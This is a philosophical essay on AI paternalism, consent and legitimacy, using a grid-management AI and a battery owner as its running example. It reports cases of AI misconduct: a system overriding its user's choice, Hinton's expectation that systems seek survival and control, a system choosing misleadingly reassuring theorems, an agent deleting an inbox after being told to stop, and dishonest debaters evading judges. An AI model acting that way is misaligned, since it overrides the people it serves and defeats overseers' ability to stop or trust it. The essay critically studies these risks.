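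Suppose the AI system that helps run the grid also manages household batteries, including Rosa's. One winter evening she wants to use her battery's whole charge to heat her orchid greenhouse. The system combines thousands of signals, which no person could do, and predicts that her street will lose power before morning and that she will be cold and regret her choice. It therefore holds back half the charge. The decision affects nobody but Rosa.

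### Why Rosa's own good is not enough

John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection to paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use power against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Other people may still reason or plead with him. Mill's principle would allow the system to argue with Rosa but not to lock her battery.

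Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill, one of which is about results. People know their own circumstances and care about them far more than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. Dworkin replies that this supports only a presumption against paternalism, since whether compulsion does more harm than good is a question of fact. Mill allowed exceptions in his writing on economics, including for people who try to decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill credited everyone with the psychology of a middle-aged man who knows what he wants. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that people choose so irrationally that the government should often stop them from defeating their own goals. A reliable AI system weakens the argument from results further. If it forecasts both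 the outage and Rosa's regret better than she does, she is not the best judge of what will make her happier tonight.

Mill's other argument is that choosing has a value of its own, and that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode". This argument does not depend on who judges better, so a better forecast does not weaken it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines the wrong more exactly as substituting one's own judgment for another person's on a matter that is properly that person's to control. *Identity Threat* illustrates this with Tina, who thinks Ursula is bad at choosing where to study and influences the decision. Ursula may well agree that Tina would choose better and still resent her influence, because being better at choosing does not entitle Tina to choose for her. Rosa could make the same objection to the company that manages her battery.

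Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops Shiffrin's view and ranks kinds of interference by how seriously they undermine a person's agency. The worst kind keeps her from considering an option at all, as the system would if it never showed Rosa that she could use the full charge. Distorting how she weighs her options, perhaps by exaggerating the risk of an outage, is less serious. Interfering only with how she carries out a decision, for example by tricking her into keeping the reserve she had already resolved to keep, is milder still.

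Cholbi uses Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect" to answer sceptics who ask why anyone should defer to judgment they know to be poor. Once a person has a certain minimum of ability, others should not treat her differently because of how far she exceeds it. The minimum does not rise when something cleverer arrives, so Rosa is as entitled to run her life as she was before she bought the battery. Someone who wanted AI systems to overrule adults would have to say that the minimum was always too low, which would imply that clever people were already entitled to run their neighbours' lives.

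Fox (2019) doubts that paternalism carries any special insult, and sees it as one form of a more general lack of respect, which genuine care for the person can temper. That seems right about a worried friend who hides Rosa's car keys. Care can excuse the company in the same way only if it explains what the company's system does. If the company holds back charge to avoid angry phone calls from customers who get cold, it can't claim that excuse.

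### Whether ignorance makes the interference soft

Mill allowed an exception that seems to favour the system. In *On Liberty* he imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a general view like this, called soft paternalism. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines it as the doctrine that paternalism can be justified only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. Someone who lacks a crucial fact may not be choosing voluntarily, but if she learns it and makes the same choice, others must respect that choice. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the man even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross.

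A company could therefore claim that its system only practices soft paternalism. It could argue that Rosa's choice is not fully voluntary, because she lacks the system's information about the outage and could not follow its reasoning. Keeping back her charge would then be no worse than pulling the man off the bridge. If this argument worked, it would cover almost every decision that an AI system understood better than the person making it.

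It does not work for Rosa, who can decide without following the system's reasoning, just as the grid operators could once they knew a plan's aims and risks. She needs to know that her street has, say, a 70% chance of losing power, that her house would fall to about 8°C, and how often such forecasts have been right. The system can tell her this in a sentence or two. Under soft paternalism, it might be allowed to hold the charge until she has read the message, but then she decides. The system has more information about the grid, but that does not entitle it to decide how many hours of cold she should accept for the sake of her orchids. Mill adds that when there is danger but no certainty, only the person taking the risk can judge whether her reason is good enough.

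Disbelief is harder to deal with. If Rosa reads the forecast and thinks it is nonsense, she may be acting on a false belief, like the man in Robert Nozick's example who jumps out of a window expecting to float upwards. Most people would grab him. But if disbelieving an AI system made a choice involuntary, nobody could voluntarily disagree with one. Rosa may also have good reason for doubt if earlier forecasts were wrong, whereas the man's belief contradicts all his experience of falling objects.

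Two limits that Dworkin proposes for paternalistic laws would help here. The authorities must carry a heavy burden of proof, and they must use any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense or inconvenience. Before it touches Rosa's battery, the company should try showing her the system's record on her street and offering her a room in a heated building if the power fails.

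Sometimes nobody can explain the danger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the bridge case, the man speaks only Japanese, so a soft paternalist may hold him until someone finds out whether he knows about the bridge. If a danger is beyond human concepts, no interpreter can explain it, and a brief hold turns into permanent control. Mill's reason for seizing the man suggests a limit on such control, because it relies on a desire the man obviously has. A system might be right to block an act that will almost certainly kill someone who plainly wants to live, even if it can't explain how. But the comparison with the bridge fails when a person would supposedly lose some good she cannot conceive of, because nobody can say that she already wants it.

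People can also agree to interference beforehand. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower him. Rosa might tell the system in autumn to keep a third of the charge in reserve, whatever she says on a cold night. Dworkin thinks rational people would accept some laws for the same reason, as "social insurance policies" against choices that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He compares this kind of agreement to a blank check and says it needs carefully defined limits. He also warns that arguments about what a rational person would accept can be disguised arguments about values. A company that decides what a rational Rosa would agree to could easily build in its own values.

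### Why it matters that children grow up

Parents constantly interfere with their children, and few people object. Dworkin explains this by saying that children lack some of the abilities that fully rational decisions require. For instance, a small child finds it very hard to wait long for a reward. But he adds a moral limit by calling parental paternalism a "wager" that the child will later recognize the wisdom of the restrictions. When Ines's parents insist that she wear her back brace, they are betting that she will be glad of it when she is thirty.

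Feinberg stated a different limit, the child's right to an open future. Children have some rights that they cannot use yet, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, and adults hold these in trust for them. Parents who never let a girl learn to read violate these rights years before she would have used them. She might grow up content and even thank them, so her later agreement would not show whether they had wronged her.

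A person's later agreement is evidence that a paternalistic decision was right only if the paternalist did not manufacture that agreement. An AI system would have a better chance of manufacturing it than most parents. If the system talks to Rosa every day and can predict what will persuade her, her gratitude ten years later may show only that it is good at persuading her.

If people never catch up, part of Dworkin's defence still holds. Rosa doesn't need to understand the forecast to see that her street lost power, and she can say whether she would rather have had the heat or the orchids. Over a few winters she could form a fair opinion of the system. But she can't form one when the danger would have been invisible or the system prevented it, because her later agreement would depend on trusting the system's account of what would have happened.

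A defender of the system might instead say that Rosa would agree if she were as intelligent as it is. Dworkin warns against this kind of argument. Some philosophers had argued that adults share many of children's deficiencies, so overruling them only does what they would do if fully rational and does not really interfere with their freedom. Dworkin saw no theoretical or practical gain in hiding the interference this way. A child can eventually grow up and contradict a prediction about what she would agree to, but if people never catch up with the system, nobody will ever be in a position to say that its prediction was wrong.

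Permanence alone does not rule out deciding for someone. Carers look after people with advanced dementia who will not recover, and nobody thinks they should stop for that reason. But those people can no longer make the ordinary decisions of their own lives, whereas Rosa and most other adults can, even if a machine could decide better. The parts of the open future idea that still apply also support leaving decisions with her. A system can keep people's options open, avoid closing them by accident, and help people learn what they can, even if they will never be its equals.

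### The case for depending on AI

Some people think this asks for more independence than anyone could safely have. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and did much of the early work on neural networks, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". According to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he expects capable systems to seek survival and more control, so people will not manage to dominate them. The only example he can find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He was still repeating the idea in February 2026. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as preferring mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother".

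Boran finds the metaphor sexist and says AI needs governance and accountability instead. She cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li also disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Thagard's objection may not be decisive, because a system could protect people reliably without having anything like a mother's body. A more serious problem with the analogy is that a baby controls its mother only because she already cares, and has no recourse if she stops. Good mothers also raise children who will one day ignore their advice, but under Hinton's proposal people would remain dependent on AI. His proposal is mainly about survival, and if it worked it would be much better than extinction, but it would not show that the AI had any right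 to decide how Rosa heats her house.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a more general account of how to treat beings of different abilities. Care means promoting another's welfare as you define it, and mainly makes sense towards those who are much less capable than you or cannot decide for themselves, such as infants and animals. Cooperation means helping others achieve goals they define, and suits those whose abilities are close to yours. Deference suits those who are trustworthy and much more capable than you. If AI systems become much more capable than people, this account seems to suggest that they should care for us and we should defer to them.

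Ngo puts two conditions together under care, but Rosa meets only one of them. Although she is much less capable than the system, she can decide for herself. Shiffrin's and Carter's arguments concern people in that position. A more capable agent can also cooperate with a less capable one, as a teacher does when helping a student finish an essay on a subject the teacher finds dull.

A related claim is that consent assumes each person is the best available judge of her own welfare. This is nearly always true among human adults, but it might be false if a benevolent superintelligence were available. On this view, such a system should still let people decide when they understand the options and want to choose, but should steer them away from dangers too complex for them. That policy is sensible for cases like the unsafe bridge, but the claim about consent is doubtful. Shiffrin observes that adults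 are entitled to eat a third chocolate bar or have another beer, and nobody believes they are always the best judges of whether they should. Their right to decide must therefore have some other basis.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a much more ambitious case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. He argues that such systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with very rapid technological change. People have a long record of moral atrocities, he argues, and seldom change their behaviour when shown that it is wrong. They might ignore the suffering of wild animals or of digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which might vastly outnumber humans.

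He does not want to hand over power today. He would first require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They would also need to be good at philosophy, have stable preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions, have succeeded in lower-stakes jobs and have no wish to lock in their current values. Even then, he would have humans make the decisions at first, in consultation with AI. But he would not give people a permanent veto. He compares such a veto to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would not improve Carlsen's play.

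Superhuman ability is harder to recognise in moral philosophy than in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning and can see who won. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks, but a system that out-argues philosophers could be persuasive without being right. Forethought, a research group, interviewed Adelstein and lists among the topics whether people could tell if an AI system were superhuman at philosophy. His interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, was sceptical that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

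Much of Adelstein's proposal is not paternalistic, because preventing people from mistreating digital minds would protect others, which Mill allows. Adelstein also suggests a compromise that would leave humans in charge of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens farther away, so Rosa could presumably keep her battery. The remaining objection is about who holds the power and whether anyone could take it back.

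### Kind masters

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree even if it never harmed us, writing that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On that theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to consider what the other sees as her interests. A dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good still dominates them, because they depend on his continued goodwill.

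Someone can hold power over people without dominating them if those people can contest the decisions. Sparrow says that a government must listen to objections, and that if it fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us.

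People could debate and decide among themselves, and use AI only to carry out their decisions. Sparrow accepts that AI can be useful in this way, but thinks the arrangement would fail with a superintelligence, which could defeat any attempt to restrain it. Even if a system would never want to harm anyone, he argues, people would remain subject to its will because it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks they would be free only if it could not act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, since its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

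Sparrow admits that a superintelligence guaranteed to be friendly strains republican intuitions, and his argument is least convincing here. Almost any friend could hurt me if her character were completely different, and I don't feel enslaved by that. The superintelligence is different because I could not leave, resist or call on anyone else if the guarantee turned out to be wrong. Sparrow's worry is much stronger when it rests on this lack of a remedy than when it rests on the mere possibility of harm.

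Healey and Pepper (2025) argue in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* that people's power over pets is illegitimate because pets have three complaints against it that nobody can answer. The paper is about actual pets, whose owners usually mean well, and does not discuss AI.

The complaint about moral independence is that a pet has its own life and does not exist for anyone else's purposes. Power over it must therefore satisfy two rules. The Subject-Focused Constraint requires power to be justified by the interests of those subject to it, and the interests of whoever holds it cannot count. An owner's enjoyment of a pet's company therefore can't help to justify the owner's control. The Source Constraint rules out power that solves a problem the would-be ruler is to blame for. In one example, Anna pushes a child into a pond because she craves the feeling of ordering people about, and only she can direct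 the rescue. Bystanders must obey her to save the child, but her power over them is not legitimate.

They next complain that owners set back a pet's interest in controlling its own life, an interest they also see in Esther the pig. However kind owners are, they decide where a dog sleeps, what it eats, whom it meets and whether it breeds. The last complaint is that a pet that depends on its owner for everything has little protection if the owner misjudges its needs, disregards them or uses the pet for the owner's ends.

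Healey and Pepper say that power over children is different partly because adults must prepare them to do without it. They quote Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who say this makes bringing up a child "very different from having a pet". By this test, an AI guardian for people who never catch up would look more like a pet owner, unless it worked to increase what they could do on their own.

The two rules also apply well to the grid. The company may make a profit, but that profit cannot help to justify its system's power over the region. If the utility dismisses the engineers who can run the grid by hand, then tells the regulator that only the AI system can keep the power on, it may be telling the truth, and people may have to rely on the system that winter. But the utility would have made itself necessary in much the way Anna did.

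### How each side can answer the other

Adelstein would say that Sparrow, like Healey and Pepper, compares AI rule with a freedom that few beings have. Humans already hold unchecked power over animals and might hold it over enormous numbers of digital minds. If AI systems treated those minds better, total disenfranchisement could fall. He compares handoff to AI with electing representatives, and notes that few people object to barring children from voting.

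Voters can remove representatives, though, and children become voters. Healey and Pepper would also not accept the claim that AI control is probably inevitable as an excuse. They point out that men in the early nineteenth century did not create the institutions that gave them power over women, but were still responsible for upholding those institutions. Similarly, companies that build AI systems cannot disclaim responsibility for people's growing dependence on those systems.

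The interests of digital minds are a better answer to these objections. The Subject-Focused Constraint excludes the interests of rulers, but digital minds would also live under the decisions, so their interests may count. If they vote, they are both rulers and subjects, like citizens in any democracy. Humans might then be a permanent minority, and the majority could dominate them unless they had rights it could not remove and courts it could not ignore. Adelstein's compromise over the solar system would need similar protections, because humans would not be secure in a territory they held only by the majority's permission.

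The two sides come closest to agreeing on reversibility. Adelstein says that an early handoff should ideally leave humans a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. Sparrow could welcome that as a form of contestation, but would ask who would enforce it against a superintelligence that disagreed. Adelstein could answer that a well-aligned system would comply, but people would then be relying on its goodwill again, which the process was meant to avoid.

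Forethought also asks whether people should instead tie themselves to the mast, as Odysseus did, and make the handoff permanent. The comparison doesn't support permanence, because Odysseus named the danger, relied on a crew he commanded, and was free again once the ship had passed the Sirens. A permanent handoff is closer to Mill's exception for a person who sells himself into slavery. Mill would not let anyone enforce that contract, because it destroys the liberty that normally gives people reason to respect a choice. Dworkin draws a narrow principle from this, which allows paternalism when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person. By that principle, people could be right to forbid themselves an irreversible handoff even if most of them wanted one. Later generations would have a stronger complaint against such a handoff, since they would never have agreed to it.

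Sparrow concedes that people should perhaps accept becoming AI's pets in some circumstances, provided they recognize the prospect as a threat. If only a superintelligence could prevent a catastrophe, many people would prefer to be safe and dominated. The system's power would then have the same kind of justification as Anna's orders to the bystanders, who had to obey her to save the child. That justification would last only as long as the emergency, and it would not excuse anyone who had caused the emergency.

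People can depend on someone without being dominated. Most patients will never know as much as their surgeon, but they can refuse the operation, find another surgeon or sue. Healey and Pepper use the philosopher Robert Goodin's list of four features that make dependence especially dangerous: power is unequal, the weaker party needs something vital, only the stronger party can supply it, and the stronger party has discretion over whether to do so. An AI system that runs the grid could easily have all four. People can do little about the difference in ability or their need for electricity, but they can change the other two. The regulator can limit what the system may decide, and the utility can keep enough engineers in practice to run the grid without it, even if they do the job less well.

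## What could replace understanding

If a utility keeps its engineers in practice, people can do without the AI system when they have to, but that doesn't help the operators understand the plans they approve in the meantime. In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), the philosopher Etye Steinberg argues that people can validly consent without full information if the right institutions protect them.

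Some AI products change how they work after people start using them. When someone agrees to use such a product, nobody can know what it will later do, so informed consent is impossible. Steinberg calls this lack of knowledge radical ignorance. It also occurs outside AI, and in some of those cases people do seem able to consent. Steinberg attributes the difference to background norms that protect people's autonomy, because these norms can make imperfectly informed consent valid.

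Such protection might resemble what surgical patients have. A patient cannot know what the surgeon will find after the first incision. But the state licenses surgeons, professional rules limit what they may do beyond the agreed operation, and the patient can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect and sue if the surgeon is negligent. She also doesn't have to approve every decision. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* says that many medical decisions rest on balancing justice and patients' welfare, not on any patient's autonomy. It adds that consent forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them.

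Suppose a woman accepts the terms of an AI assistant in March, and after an update in June it starts moving money between her bank accounts. By the standards of surgery, her March consent might cover the June version if an independent tester had checked the update, the assistant had to ask her again before taking a new kind of action, she could leave without losing her money or records, and the developer had to pay for any mistakes. If the terms instead let the developer change anything and disclaim all liability, her consent covers very little.

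The grid operators have almost none of these protections. Even if the utility supplied them, the operators' situation would still differ from surgery, because the people who license and sue surgeons can call on others who understand surgery. An institution can limit the damage from a plan that nobody understands, but it can't vouch for the plan unless someone can test it.

### Four ways the law responds when consent fails

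Lawyers have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that American law relies more and more on consent while people trust consent less, in areas as different as online contracts, sex, employment and plea bargaining. They find the same four responses to this problem in each area.

The most common approach is to lower the standard, so that clicking a box creates a contract whether or not the customer knows its terms. Levinson and Pozen acknowledge that the law has reasons for doing this. Even poor consent is some evidence of what people want, and a court that required real understanding could throw most everyday contracts into doubt. The utility that logs "approved" when an operator presses yes lowers the standard in the same way.

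Lawmakers can also ban some actions regardless of consent. Some universities ban relationships between teachers and students even when both say yes, and a legislature could forbid certain uses of personal data no matter who agrees to them. A regulator could likewise make it unlawful for an AI system to cut power to a hospital that has no backup, even if an operator approves. Such bans take a choice away from people, who may not trust whoever makes it for them.

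A third response is to strengthen the rules that protect consent. European data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and lets people withdraw it at any time. Levinson and Pozen think such reforms have had limited success, because disclosure rules often give people too little information, too much or the wrong kind.

They prefer to change the conditions that make consent hard to give, for example by limiting the power of large technology firms or by helping workers bargain together. They admit that this has a drawback, which they call a "consent–consent tradeoff". A union can win its members a better contract partly because it binds workers who would have preferred to negotiate alone.

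Levinson and Pozen suggest a way to choose between these responses. The case for relying on consent is weakest where people value it mainly for its results and it regularly fails to produce them. A person's own agreement to surgery or sex matters whatever the results. But an operator's approval of voltage settings serves mainly to catch bad plans, so a utility that finds a better way to catch them has little reason to keep asking for approval, except on the questions of value that people can answer.

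### Checking a result without following it

Mathematicians can now be certain that a proof is correct without following it. If the theorem and proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from earlier steps and the accepted axioms. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, even if the proof runs to millions of steps and comes from an AI system that nobody trusts.

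A proof checker confirms a theorem only as stated. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, also in a form that computers can check, that blowup can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Someone who reads only that a computer has confirmed blowup can't tell which theorem it confirmed, because the checker would accept either. To tell them apart, a person has to read the statement and know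 what "smooth" and "force" mean in it.

A grid company could use the same method. Suppose its system proves that after all 40,000 changes, the failure of any single component will not overload a power line. The operators could trust the proof without following it, even if they distrusted the system. But they would need to notice that it covers only one failure at a time, whereas a storm may bring down two lines at once. The theorem also doesn't cover which towns lose power first. And it applies to a mathematical model of the grid. If the model gives an old transformer its original capacity when age has reduced it by a fifth, the transformer may burn out even though the theorem is true.

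The engineers would therefore have to agree on the statement to be proved before the system looked for a proof, and test the model against measurements from the real grid. This is far less work than following 40,000 changes, but errors or deception could then enter through the statement instead of the proof. If the system writes its own theorem, it can choose one that is easy to prove and sounds reassuring, much as it could choose the most appealing of ten truthful summaries.

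### Letting AI systems argue before a human judge

Many important claims about a plan have no proof. One way to check them is to have a person watch a second AI system argue against the first. A single adviser is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time would have left people scoring about 69%, slightly below the 70% they scored alone.

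In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed an alternative in which two AI systems take opposite sides and attack each other's claims, so that the judge needs to settle only the point on which they finally disagree. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

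At its best, debate would let a person settle a dispute about the grid plan's 40,000 changes by examining one. One system, the proposer, might say that the plan is safe, and the other, the critic, that it endangers a hospital. The critic says the fault lies in the first 20,000 changes, the proposer denies it, and they divide the disputed half again. After 16 halvings, they disagree about a single change, which an engineer can look up.

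Halving the list of changes can isolate a fault in a single change, but not one that comes from the way thousands of harmless changes interact. Barnes and Christiano describe a more general version of this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that it must contain a mistake, although neither side can find it. The honest debater can say only that the argument is probably wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

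Human judges were more accurate with debate in these experiments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested people on questions about stories they couldn't read. Human debaters who had read the stories argued over the answers and quoted passages. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of task, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested disputed facts. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after one system advised them.

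The judges in the story experiments could have understood the text but had no access to it. Half an hour of reading would have closed the gap, and a quotation could settle a dispute because the judge understood it at once. The grid operators could not close their gap with half an hour of reading. These results therefore support using debate where the relevant facts are buried, as they were in the long activity logs that Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers. They are much weaker evidence that debate would help with plans that people cannot understand even with all the facts in view.

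### Approving limits in advance

The operators could also decide beforehand what the system may do, instead of judging each plan. Medical research uses a similar approach called broad consent, in which people who give tissue or data agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet. Researchers then don't have to ask again for each study, but *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) warns that broad consent can undermine participants' autonomy because they learn too little about those future uses.

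Rules made in advance are appealing for AI agents because people can decide once, calmly, before any approval prompt arrives. Yan's August 2026 study, whose case-by-case approvals were discussed earlier, tested whether such rules protect people better. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

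| | Person decides every action (34 people) | AI model reviews first (44) | Person writes rules first (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an action beyond the task | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

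After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the extra actions than those who decided every case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the group with AI review was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over one day.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they usually approved those prompts. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. Some participants also changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 prompted actions that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take.

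Rules worked better when they settled the decision in advance. "Allow" and "never" rules blocked 31 of the 46 extra actions they covered, or 67%, whereas people blocked only 33% of those that "ask" rules sent back to them. The comparison is rough, since cautious people probably wrote more of the "never" rules. Every time the assistant read private information, it was going beyond its task, so "never" would have been the perfect rule for that category, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

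The AI reviewer referred all seven extra actions to the participant, who then approved nearly half of them, so better detection would not protect people who approve the actions referred to them.

The study lasted only about 11 minutes, and participants' own money and messages weren't at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers. The results don't show that rules fail in general. Power grid operators have far more reason to write firm rules than someone booking a pretend trip to the airport.

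Rules set in advance still require understanding. People have to foresee which cases to prohibit, and something has to recognise those cases when they arise. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated bans on each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. A rule against disabling the overload protection is only as reliable as the method for identifying which of the 40,000 changes would disable it, and the system that proposed the changes shouldn't be the one to identify them.

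### Small steps and a way out

If nobody can tell beforehand whether a plan is good, people can try a small part of it and reverse it if it goes wrong. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. Under the standard for children's assent to research, letting the countdown run out does not count as approval. The countdown is acceptable only if the user has already authorized that kind of action, in which case it gives her a last chance to stop a particular instance.

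Working in small steps often lets people judge an AI's results when they can't judge its reasoning. An operator who can't follow 40,000 changes can still see whether the lights are on. But she has to know what state she would return the grid to and how long she has to do it. A utility can restore a voltage setting in seconds, but not a burned-out transformer or a patient whose ventilator stopped during the outage. Some harms also appear only after it is too late to undo them. If the changes weaken the grid only at the winter peak, a trial in May won't reveal the problem, and by January the engineers may have built other settings on top of them.

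A run of successful steps is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the utility divides the plan into 20 stages, and all 20 go well. If every stage had carried a 14% risk of an outage, there would have been about a 5% chance of this result (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a risk of 1 in 500 per stage with the same confidence would take about 1,500 stages without an outage. Small steps help mainly by limiting the damage from each mistake, and much less by showing that the next step is safe.

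People also need to be able to leave the whole arrangement. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* notes that participants in nearly all research may withdraw their consent at any time, and asks whether a similar right could exist for AI. The Goethe-Institut imagines regular "consent check-ins" and a right to disconnect, but doubts whether disconnecting is still possible.

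A right to stop an AI agent needs a mechanism to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction to stop was only more text for the model to process. A switch outside the model's control would have worked however the model interpreted her words.

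Withdrawal also has to be practical. Someone who leaves a drug trial goes back to ordinary treatment, but a region that stops using an AI system to run its grid needs engineers who can take over the same day. A resident who dislikes the plan also can't withdraw alone, because her house can't be supplied under the old settings while her neighbours use the new ones.

### People whom nobody asked

Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, points out that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but the pedestrians it might hit do not. The forms protect the company from the buyer, who is the person most able to look after himself, and do nothing for anyone else. Similarly, the operators' approval can't be the consent of the two towns' residents.

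In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that consent usually couldn't justify such decisions even if companies did ask everyone. Whoever designs or runs an automated system that makes decisions about people has power over them, meaning the ability to unilaterally affect their interests. Among free and equal people, such power needs a justification, which informed and voluntary consent would provide. But people often don't know that an automated system is being used on them, so they can't consent to it. Even with much better explanations, some people would not understand enough to consent.

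Stone and Mittelstadt think the lack of choice is the more serious problem. A defendant can't pick a court that doesn't use risk scores. Sometimes every provider uses automation, or the one that doesn't is too far away. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so their consent would be the least voluntary. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent may justify automated decisions when little is at stake and people can reasonably go without the service, but not when the stakes are high. The grid clearly doesn't meet these conditions, since a family can't be expected to move house to avoid a software system.

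Neither good results nor popularity can supply the missing justification. Shiffrin argued that being good at making a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it. The public can also be mistaken about who deserves its trust, as it was about Volkswagen before the emissions scandal. If 80% of residents said in a survey that they were happy with the grid system, that would be useful information, but it wouldn't give anyone authority.

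Stone and Mittelstadt accept that power which is already legitimate needs no second justification, but they say automation often creates a new power or gives an existing one to somebody new. The utility's legal authority to run the grid may therefore not cover the AI system, even if the company argues that it is just a new tool. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stays in jail before trial, a decision that had belonged to the state. If the grid company's engineers decided how heavily the system weighs cost against fairness between towns, they too made a public decision that nobody gave them the authority to make.

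The principles Gabriel looks for, which no reasonable person could reject, may not settle such a decision. Stone and Mittelstadt think such principles work for basic matters like equal political rights but are too general for detailed ones. To prevent one crime, a court might detain some defendants who would never have reoffended, and reasonable people disagree about how many is too many. They would also disagree about how many extra hours without power it would be fair to impose on two towns to reduce blackouts across the region.

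Stone and Mittelstadt therefore look to democracy, which gives people who disagree equal influence over the outcome. Legislatures already authorize insurers without setting individual premiums, by deciding who may sell insurance, how much capital they need and on what grounds they may not discriminate. A legislature could likewise set limits for grid systems and leave engineering decisions, such as voltage settings, to experts. People would need to understand what is at stake in those limits and have real means to contest decisions and remove the people who made them. Existing democracies fall short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt hold that an imperfect process still confers some legitimacy.

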